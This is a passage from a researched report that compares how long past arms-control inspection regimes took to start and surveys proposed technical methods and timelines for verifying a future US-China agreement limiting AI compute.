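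That material includes an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it before the attacks, but they now do not know how much survived or where it is. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but the images cannot show what is inside. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The attacks began before inspectors could visit it for the first time, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

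On returning, IAEA inspectors would first check whether their seals are intact and whether anything is missing. If the seals have survived, the old measurements may still be useful. If somebody has moved the uranium or the bombing has scattered it, inspectors will have to establish a new baseline in damaged and possibly dangerous buildings. Having trained inspectors and a safeguards agreement more than fifty years old has not shortened this wait, because Iran controls access to the sites.

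### How far these cases apply to equals

All three countries accepted inspections under pressure. Iraq had just lost a war, Syria wanted to avoid air strikes, and Iran was under severe economic sanctions. The inspections also went in one direction. Iraq could not demand to visit American missile bases, so nobody had to negotiate reciprocal inspection rights, which took up much of the preparation for the INF Treaty. Two great powers would each have to open secret sites, and would probably spend much longer arguing about access.

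The Security Council can impose inspections on Iraq or Syria, but each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution against itself. Inspecting any of those five would therefore require its consent, which it could give quickly by applying a treaty provisionally or making a political commitment, as Syria and Iran did.

This objection applies most strongly to predicting from the fast cases how soon rivals would agree to inspections, and less to predicting how long the practical work would take after they agree. If the host cooperates, flying in a team, granting it immunity and visiting a couple of dozen declared sites should take roughly as long in a powerful state as in a weak one. The quick baseline inspections under the INF Treaty support this.

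Coercion also makes some parts of verification slower. A government that accepts inspectors to avoid being bombed has a strong reason to hide whatever it can, as Iraq and Syria both did. Inspectors spent years correcting the two countries' weapons declarations, but that may be a poor guide to how long verification would take under an agreement that both sides want. Syria offers a rough comparison between unwilling and willing governments, because the OPCW learned more about undeclared weapons under the new government in the first half of 2026 than in many years of questioning Assad's officials. But the new government had no reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, whereas a great power would still have its own secrets to protect.

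Pressure also does not reliably produce access. The threat of air strikes helped bring inspectors into Syria in 2013, but the air strikes on Iran in 2025 drove inspectors out and gave the government a reason to keep them out. Iran's interim deal of 2013 was closer to an ordinary bargain. Each side gave something up at the start, and inspectors got daily access within two months.

A great power can also admit foreign monitors quickly without being coerced. The Soviet Union did so in 1986 when it let in American seismologists, although that was a much smaller concession than opening a weapons plant.

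## The delays compared, and what set the pace

The OPCW's inspectors reached Damascus 17 days after the United States and Russia announced their framework for Syria's chemical weapons. The organisation's first inspection had come 1,600 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. By 2013 the convention was in force and the OPCW had trained staff, so most of the work that had delayed the first inspection was already done.

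The table compares the main cases by two lags, both ending at the first inspection. The first starts at signature or, where nobody signed a treaty, at the resolution, framework or deal that set the terms. The second starts when the treaty entered into force or the inspection terms took effect. "Over" means only a minimum is known, and waits that have not ended are counted up to 30 November 2026. A dash means the case lacked the step or the step has no single clear date.

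| Case | Political agreement | Signature | In force | First declaration | First inspection or data | Full operation | Days from signature | Days from entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Treaties between equals* | | | | | | | | |
| Partial Test Ban | 25 July 1963 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | – | Already running | – | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold Test Ban | – | 3 July 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | 1988 | By 1992 | – | Over 6,005 | – |
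| INF | – | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 July 1988 | 21 Mar 1990 | 206 | 30 |
| START I | – | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | – | 1 Mar 1995 (planned) | June 1995 at the earliest | 1,309 | 86 |
| New START | 6 July 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Due 22 Mar 2011 | 13 Apr 2011 | Due by Feb 2014 | 370 | 67 |
| *Multilateral treaties* | | | | | | | | |
| Biological weapons | – | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | – | None | None planned | Over 19,900 | Over 18,800 |
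| NPT safeguards, North Korea | – | 12 Dec 1985 (joined) | 10 Apr 1992 | 4 May 1992 | May 1992 | Never | About 2,350 | 24 to 51 |
| Conventional forces in Europe | – | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | – | 17 July 1992 | – | 606 | 115 days early |
| Open Skies | – | 24 Mar 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | – | 2002 or later | – | Over 3,570 | – |
| Chemical weapons | – | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | Due 29 May 1997 | 1 June 1997 | May 2000 at the earliest | 1,600 | 33 |
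| CTBT sensors | – | 24 Sept 1996 | Not yet | – | Already running | Unfinished | 0 | – |
| CTBT inspections | – | 24 Sept 1996 | Not yet | – | None | Unfinished | Over 11,024 | – |
| *Imposed or crisis arrangements* | | | | | | | | |
| Iraq 1991 | 3 Apr 1991 | – | 14 May 1991 | 18 Apr 1991 | 15 May 1991 | Mar 1996 at the earliest | 42 | 1 |
| Iraq 2002 | 8 Nov 2002 | – | 8 Nov 2002 | – | 27 Nov 2002 | Never | 19 | 19 |
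| Syria | 14 Sept 2013 | – | 27 Sept 2013 | Due 21 Sept 2013 | 1 Oct 2013 | Unfinished | 17 | 4 |
| Iran, interim deal | 24 Nov 2013 | – | 20 Jan 2014 | – | 20 Jan 2014 | – | 57 | 0 |
| Iran, 2015 deal | 14 July 2015 | – | 16 Jan 2016 | – | Already running | – | 0 | 0 |
| Iran, bombed sites | June 2026 | June 2026 | – | – | None | Unfinished | Over 159 | – |

The medians below exclude the three cases where monitoring was already running, because those parties did not have to wait for it. They also exclude the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not provide for inspectors.

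| Group | Median days from signature | Range | Median days from entry into force | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaties between equals | 840 (4 cases) | 206 to over 6,005 | 67 (3 cases) | 30 to 86 |
| Multilateral treaties | About 2,350 (5 cases) | 606 to over 11,024 | About 30 (3 cases) | 115 days early to about 50 |
| Imposed or crisis arrangements | 42 (5 cases) | 17 to over 159 | 2.5 (4 cases) | 0 to 19 |

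These medians depend heavily on which cases are included. Adding the 1963 test ban to the first group would cut its median from 840 days to 370. If South Africa, whose safeguards agreement took 68 days, represented the NPT instead of North Korea, the multilateral median would fall to 1,600. Even if the five multilateral cases were a random sample, there would be a one in 16 chance that the true median lay outside their range. With four cases, the chance would be one in eight. The cases are not a random sample, and some failures are missing. START II, for example, never entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

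The second lag is more consistent. In all ten cases that have one, the first inspection came within three months of the terms taking effect. Negotiators wrote some of these intervals into the texts, but inspectors still seldom took long to start once they had legal authority.

### The critical path

If ratification takes 300 days and training inspectors takes 200, inspections can begin after 300 days if the two happen at the same time, or after 500 if training starts only after ratification. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the *critical path*. Only shortening the critical path saves time, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

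For a first inspection, the arithmetic is roughly:

days to first inspection = the longer of (legal steps, preparing inspectors) + final steps

New START's legal steps took 363 days: 303 to bring the treaty into force, then a fixed 60-day wait before inspections. Inspectors were preparing at the same time. Myers (2010), in *Implementation of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection and Escort Provisions*, told the Senate that his agency, which had absorbed OSIA, would certify its inspectors between May and October. Barksdale Air Force Base's *New START mock inspection* (2010) reports that a team from the agency rehearsed at the Louisiana bomber base in July, five months before the Senate voted. If certification finished on the last day of October, the inspectors were ready on day 206 and could have taken another 157 days without delaying inspections.

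| Case | Legal steps | Preparing inspectors | Final steps | First inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START, as it happened | 363 | 206 | 7 | Day 370 |
| New START, inspectors ready at signature | 363 | 0 | 7 | Day 370 |
| New START, in force at signature | 60 | 206 | 7 | Day 213 |
| Syria, as it happened | 13 | 0 | 4 | Day 17 |
| Syria, inspectors trained from scratch | 13 | 140 | 4 | Day 144 |

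Having inspectors ready at signature would therefore have saved no time under New START. A quicker departure could have removed at most the seven days between the right to inspect and the first team's arrival. Removing the 303-day wait for entry into force would have saved only 157 days, because inspections would then have had to wait for training. That estimate may be too low, since the agency planned its training knowing that the Senate had not voted and, with START I veterans on its staff, could probably have finished it sooner.

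Syria's timetable depended on having inspectors who could arrive within four days of the plan's approval. The OPCW's first recruits had needed a 20-week course. If training had started only with the framework, the first team would have landed on 5 February 2014, even with no time allowed for recruitment. That was the deadline for nearly all of Syria's declared chemicals to have left the country. Borrowing specialists from governments, as UNSCOM did in 1991, would have been quicker. UNSCOM's first chemical team started work in Iraq 67 days after the ceasefire resolution. The same delay after the framework would have meant starting in Syria on 20 November, almost three weeks after inspectors had seen the declared production equipment put out of use.

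### Which step came last

A step set the pace if speeding up only that step would have made the first inspection happen sooner. By that test, legal steps set the pace in nine of the 15 waits.

| Step | Cases where it set the pace | Days from signature or decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | INF, START I, New START, conventional forces, Open Skies, chemical weapons, CTBT inspections, Iraq 1991, Syria | 17 to over 11,024 |
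| Access | North Korea, Iran's interim deal, Iran's bombed sites | 57 to about 2,350 |
| Method | Threshold Test Ban, biological weapons | Over 6,005 to over 19,900 |
| Organisation | Iraq 2002 | 19 |
| Construction | None | – |

Some of these classifications are debatable. North Korea's missing safeguards agreement was formally a legal delay, but the government was keeping inspectors out of plants it did not want them to see. The Threshold Test Ban belongs only partly under method, because successive American governments also had political reasons not to ratify it. The INF Treaty was close to a tie, since OSIA would have had to cut its rehearsals short if the Senate had voted in time for inspections to start on 1 May.

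A good deal of the delay classed as legal was also political. Simpler paperwork would have done little to speed up New START, because its supporters still had to win the vote in the Senate.

After the first inspection, other steps cause more of the delay. Construction did not delay any first inspection, but it is a large part of why the test ban's sensor network is unfinished after thirty years. The X-ray system at Votkinsk started 628 days after the first INF inspection. Access mattered more in Iraq, which refused long-term monitoring until more than two years after inspectors first arrived. A government that wants some verification quickly should therefore start with the legal steps. If it wants complete verification, it also has to secure sites for equipment and lasting cooperation from the host.

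### What the arms control datasets measure

A larger sample would help separate these causes. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University that covers arms control agreements since 1817. The centre released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later. Its four linked datasets record the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their verification mechanisms and the connections between them. Teams at a two-day research event in April 2026 used the data for short studies.

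In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements by their strongest form of oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, but the count gives a minor protocol the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's weaponry goes unchecked. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Most of the experience is therefore decades old, and few officials now working have taken a new verification system from signature to its first inspection.

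*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores how demanding verification is in 31 agreements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the most weight, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The other two variables are the inspectors' independence and the provisions on national technical means. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The team chose the weights itself, and its online tool lets users change them. The score describes a treaty's provisions, whether or not anyone is carrying them out, so START I would have scored the same in 1993, when it had no inspectors in the field, as in 1996.

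*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, divides the institutions that inspect under multilateral agreements into new and existing ones. A body created by the treaty runs 26 per cent of the mechanisms, and an existing outside body runs 21 per cent. Using an existing body should save time because nobody has to set up an organisation, but the study did not test this. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* examines only what sets off an inspection.

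None of these studies reports how long verification took to start, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's description of its datasets mentions no such measure. Charts in the centre's *AMC Data* come closest. They show how long states took to join the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. An older dataset by Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, gives signature and entry-into-force dates for agreements since 1945. Researchers could use it to measure the wait between signature and entry into force across many more cases, but they would still have to search each inspectorate's records for the dates of the first inspection and full operation.

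### Other explanations for the delays

The rule about which states must ratify matters more than the number of parties. Suppose that each state has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying within five years, independently of the others. A treaty that needs two particular states then has an 81 per cent chance of entering into force within five years. One that needs 44 particular states, as the test ban does, has a chance of about 1 per cent, while one that needs any 65 out of 150 is almost certain to succeed. Real governments watch what their rivals do, so these figures only illustrate how much requiring particular states can reduce a treaty's chances. START I had two signatories, but the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 raised the number of parties to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, and the last of them delayed the rest. Once in force, the INF Treaty, which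 needed two ratifications, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65, reached a first inspection about equally fast.

The scores from Wan and colleagues provide little evidence that more intrusive verification takes longer to start, even though it exposes more secrets and gives legislators more to object to. Among START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7), the wait from signature does rise with the score, but the Soviet collapse explains most of START I's delay. The pattern reverses outside this group. Open Skies scored only 36.5 and took almost ten years to enter into force, and the Biological Weapons Convention, at 18.8, still has no inspectors.

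Iraq in 1991 is the best test of whether inheriting an existing institution speeds up verification, because every team worked under the same resolution and in the same country, and their delays are counted from the same date. The IAEA's experienced nuclear inspectors started 25 to 79 days before UNSCOM's newly assembled teams. Some of the difference may be due to the order in which UNSCOM chose to send those teams.

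Knowledge inherited from an earlier treaty can save more time than inherited staff. START I's baseline inspections covered 71 sites in the former Soviet states and 38 in the United States, as Carey reported in February 1995. They were due to last 120 days, according to Govan, who then ran OSIA. New START could skip this step because the START I records already existed. Myers counted 35 Russian sites open to inspection under the new treaty, so at 18 inspections a year American teams would have needed almost two years to visit each one once. Without the earlier records, they would have spent much of that time working with declarations they had never checked.

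Imposed inspections started sooner than those under any treaty, which suggests that an imbalance of power shortens the delay. But the weaker states also skipped ratification, and there are too few cases to separate the two effects. North Korea and Iran have both kept inspectors out despite pressure from stronger states. Power seems to help most when it leads to a quick, binding decision to admit inspectors, as it did in Syria.

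Urgency has the most uneven record. It helped to produce the 1963 test ban, which the parties could monitor at once, and the 1974 treaty, whose verification took more than 16 years to enter into force. In 2009 the two presidents told their negotiators to finish New START "at an early date", according to the White House (2009). START I was due to expire five months later, but the talks took nine months.

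Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, offers a reason for this unevenness. From interviews with 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and a review of ten treaties, he found that a treaty needs a sense of urgency to start, but that in most cases people had already worked for years, sometimes decades, on definitions and possible verification methods. He chose the ten treaties partly for their high ratification and compliance, so we can learn little from them about prepared treaties that failed. The contrast between 1963 and 1974 still fits his account, because monitoring methods that both governments accepted were ready only for the 1963 treaty.

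## How long the parts of an AI verification system would take to build

At the end of November 2026, the United States and China had no agreement limiting AI development. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither includes any means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet working in mid-November.

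If the two governments later agree on limits, how soon verification can start will depend partly on which methods are ready by then, as it did with the test bans of 1963 and 1974. Inspectors could already count chips and interview staff. The devices that would show what the chips are computing exist mainly as designs and small prototypes, and published estimates of the time needed to develop them range from one to five years.

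### What a verifier has to establish

Most proposals focus on *compute*, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training* builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called *weights*, and *inference* means running the finished model. Both need large numbers of specialised chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms.

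According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that the other side uses its declared compute as it claims, and that it has no large amount of undeclared compute, whether in a secret data centre or in many scattered chips. The working paper, written for the American research institute RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave smaller users alone.

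An agreement also needs a *compute threshold*, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Suppose a treaty limited each training run to 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. It would take 5,000 chips 58 days to reach the limit. A data centre with 100,000 chips could therefore break the rule with 5 per cent of its capacity, so the verifier would have to account for nearly all the work at large sites as well as look for small hidden sites.

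### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

Each side would probably start by declaring its data centres and AI chips. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could begin immediately if the host country let inspectors in. They wrote their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which grades more than a dozen mechanisms by readiness, also lists physical inspection as usable now.

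"Immediately" refers only to the technology. As under the INF Treaty, the two governments would still have to recruit inspectors and agree on what the inspectors could see.

Governments may also lack the information for an accurate declaration. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In China, several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, with no specialised central body. The paper covers incident reports, but a full declaration of chips would probably need new reporting rules too.

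Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor production at a small number of sites. Chips already in use are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA. This might improve their records of where chips go, but China is not a party and has criticised such groupings as exclusive, so it may not accept those records as a baseline.

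Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI, would track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the two countries had ten million AI chips between them (an invented figure), 150,000 would be untracked, which is 30 times the number needed to break the hypothetical treaty in two months. The untracked chips would be much less useful if their owners could not gather them in one place, but developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

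Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared sites. Large data centres are conspicuous because of their size, power lines and cooling equipment. A group of 5,000 chips is harder to spot because it needs roughly 7.5 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and many factories use that much. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

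If governments reach a deal before better tools are ready, intelligence agencies will probably have to do much of the checking, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In its 2026 proposals, IFP urges US agencies to use human sources, intercepted communications, infrared images and records of chip sales to find out where foreign rivals keep their compute and how they use it. IFP doesn't say when this intelligence would be good enough to check a deal. Outsiders can't judge how much the agencies already know, and an agency may be unwilling to reveal its evidence when it suspects a violation.

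### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. A treaty could protect and reward people who do, and could let inspectors interview staff and compare their accounts. Neither approach needs new equipment. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, and say interviews also have precedents.

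Nobody knows how well whistleblowers would work as a check on a government determined to cheat. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and the real chances might be lower because a government could choose loyal people and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues similarly say that the result depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

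A whistleblower programme also needs a safe way for someone inside a closed state to contact inspectors. A legislature can pass a law protecting whistleblowers fairly quickly, but employees may take years to trust it.

### Network taps

A *network tap* is a device on a data cable that copies the traffic passing through it. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any AI data centre, on its links to the outside world or between machines inside it.

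Neither side would let a rival read this traffic, which contains trade secrets and customers' data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, proposes a way round this:

1. The tap calculates a *hash* of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
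2. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching data into a sealed computer system at the site.
3. The system checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared work again and compares the results.
4. It reports only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the operator ran an approved model.

The operator can't replace incriminating data afterwards, because the replacement would not match the hash. Checking a small sample can be enough if a violation involves many pieces of work. If auditors check one in 10,000 pieces at random, a violation spread over 30,000 pieces has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. This assumes that the taps recorded all the work and that the checking system would recognise the violation.

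Cankaya argues that a government cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, so it will hold back if the chance of being caught multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught exceeds the expected gain. But faults in the equipment could also look like cheating. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened two million a day and one in a million failed by accident, it would raise more than 700 false alarms a year. The two governments would need long trials to learn what normal faults look like, and an agreed procedure for investigating them.

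Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install in weeks or months, using parts that are already on the market, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. IFP puts the price of a modern rack of AI servers at more than $3 million, so the limit would be about $300,000 a rack. These are design requirements, and nobody has shown that a finished system would meet them. Installation also couldn't begin until somebody had designed, tested and manufactured the equipment.

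*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes taps for every cable that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. Amodo, a British hardware company, is building a pilot. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the pilot combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

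A cruder method restricts the network instead of recording it. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry users' questions and a finished model's answers, but not the much larger amount of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

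### Power meters and jointly trusted computers

Inspectors could also measure a data centre's activity from outside its chips, with power meters and other analog sensors. They would estimate how much computing the site had done and subtract the declared work they had confirmed. If too little was left over for a forbidden training run, the site would pass. Researchers call this *compute accounting*.

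Measurement errors could hide a treaty violation. Lucid Computing, a start-up that is testing verification equipment, aims to estimate the computing done by Nvidia H100 chips from their power use to within 10 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a consistent 10 per cent underestimate would hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to break the hypothetical treaty in a month. As with the American estimates of Soviet test yields, averaging would not remove such an error.

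Specialists disagree about how ready these methods are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists power monitoring and workload classification among the methods governments could deploy now. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell training from inference by power use if a state were trying to disguise its work. Both may be right, because a method that works in a company with nothing to hide could fail against a government that alters its power use to avoid detection.

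Taps and sensors both need a cluster of computers to repeat the declared work. The host has to trust this cluster to keep its secrets, and the verifier has to trust it to give correct results. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that engineers could already build data centres with very strong protection for model weights. That would help protect the host's secrets, but the verifier would still need a reason to believe the results. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Cankaya's design would avoid relying on any single chip by running the same calculation on several machines from different suppliers and comparing the results.

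IFP mentions a more speculative option, in which an AI system reads the confidential material, reports only whether the operator kept to the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. This would replace some of the specialised checking software, but both governments would first have to agree that the AI system was honest and secure.

### Security features inside chips

A chip might prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

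Some chips already on sale have useful features. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, runs approved code in a protected area where others can't read the data. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but that owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

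New chips take years to design and produce. Cankaya adds that nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip wasn't secretly altered during manufacture. A Chinese verifier would have little reason to trust a report from an American chip, and vice versa.

One alternative is to put a separate security processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Design and testing that started then would have finished by late 2026, but in 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this approach as needing research and development, along with hardware off-switches, meters inside chips and methods of proving how a company trained a model. The estimate may still be right,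 since it covered only how long the work would take once someone started it.

### The published estimates

| What would be ready | Estimate | Source | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts by inspectors | Immediately | Scher and Thiergart | The host grants access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues | Effectiveness is unknown |
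| Installation of taps and checking computers | Weeks or months | Cankaya | The equipment is already designed and tested |
| One retrofitted security processor | Less than two years | Scher and Thiergart | Covers design and testing only |
| Verification technology for Plan A | One to two years | *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | A joint American and Chinese effort |
| Checks on computation in data centres | A few years, or five | Harack and colleagues | Serious effort and major investment |

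The longest estimate comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They judge that rules on what data centres compute would be unverifiable if governments adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "within a few years". Their scheme needs simple, special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and one data centre that all parties have verified together, where they can run confidential checks.

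They made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what anyone can do with a given amount of compute, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. An agreement that exempted military systems, for example, might be verifiable sooner, but it would leave a large loophole.

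The forecast varies with the kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a project in which they pool resources for a shared purpose. The researchers expect that after five years of effort, a system for detecting AI emergencies would still be only "maybe" verifiable, and limits on AI weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree.

Baker and colleagues don't estimate how many years the work would take. They found a plausible way to solve every problem they identified, but expect that states could evade the device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. The open problems include checking that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed, building tamper-proof cases for servers and predicting how much power a given task should use. Their paper had not been through formal peer review.

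The Plan A figure is the weakest because it comes from a short news summary. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* lists verification among the areas that need more research.

### Who is preparing what

Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by what IFP calls optimistic measures. When the INF Treaty's inspection agency opened, officials expected it to need up to 400 people. The comparison is loose, because the agency was hiring inspectors to use existing methods, but it suggests that the "serious effort" in the Oxford-led forecast has not begun. The forecast's five years would end in 2030 only if that effort had started in mid-2025.

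Public budgets are also small. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US federal agency for testing AI, at about $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. Both bodies mainly test AI models, so these are not verification budgets. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP also estimates that an ideal cluster for building verification prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which would exceed CAISI's current annual budget.

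IFP says no organisation is now responsible for making sure verification technology is ready if governments need it soon. It proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists, co-led by CAISI, to set targets and pay for research. The consortium would give researchers access to real AI hardware and arrange for a fully verifiable data centre to be built. IFP also wants research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose predecessor ran the Vela project to detect nuclear tests.

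Its most unusual proposal is a contest in which each team receives a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would test whether the equipment works against people trying to defeat it, as OSIA's staff tested their procedures by playing Soviet inspectors.

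Related work on security is further along. A workshop in July 2026 brought together speakers from CAISI, RAND, Amazon's cloud division and several chip and computer companies to discuss standards for protecting AI data centres, according to the agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency. Strong security would not show a rival what a data centre was doing, but it would make verification easier to accept, because operators want to be sure that monitoring equipment won't help anyone steal their models.

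Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* has the most detailed test plan. The company is adding monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, that a government-funded research institute uses for everyday work. The equipment is meant to confirm where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. The institute will run a *red team*, a group that tries to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see the team's plan in advance. Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

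The project will last 18 months, so if it began in the summer of 2026, it would end in early 2028. Lucid Computing says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips, and equipment of this kind can't detect undeclared chips. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a test site in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one cabinet there and says AI chips are not guaranteed.

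AI companies have supported the general idea but made few specific commitments. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace of AI. The White House accord that technology companies signed in September commits them to find and fix security problems. According to Lee and Hedlin, it neither requires them to report to regulators nor sets reporting deadlines. None of these commits a company to installing monitoring equipment in its data centres.

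Cooperation between American and Chinese specialists is at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how to turn general aims into specific claims that each side could check. It groups the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says they "vary in maturity". It also considers how the two countries could do research that both would trust. A jointly developed device would have an advantage over a purely American one, because Chinese engineers would have examined the design before anyone asked their government to accept it. The US Treasury Secretary said in November that the two governments would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems, which might give their officials practice at technical cooperation.

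### Why the estimates may be wrong

Most of the estimates come from people who are developing these methods or want governments to fund them. They may have better information than anyone else, but they also have reasons to present the work as achievable. Several of the estimates cover only part of the time needed. The two-year estimate for designing and testing a processor excludes the time to make hundreds of thousands of copies and install them. *How to Catch a GPU* considers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Even familiar technology can be slow to install at a secret site, as the X-ray system at Votkinsk was.

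Testing against determined opponents has barely started. According to Lucid, a progress review by Amodo found that the basic algorithms had advanced well, but that physical security, tap installation and the security of the checking computers were not on track. Red teams had not yet begun work on repeated computation. If they find serious faults, designers will have to change the equipment and test it again, and nobody knows how many rounds this will take.

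What the system needs to detect may also change while engineers are building it. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a dangerous model, 2,500 hidden chips could do what 5,000 did before, and a system designed to find the larger group might miss the smaller one. Separately, Baker and colleagues warn that a limit might fail to prevent the danger even if inspectors confirm perfectly that a model stayed below it.

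Some verification could also be ready sooner, because Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for better technology. A government that lets inspectors live at a data centre, examine its cables and interview its engineers needs fewer advanced devices than one that keeps them outside. The two governments would have to accept a greater risk to their secrets, but they might do so if they feared the alternative enough.

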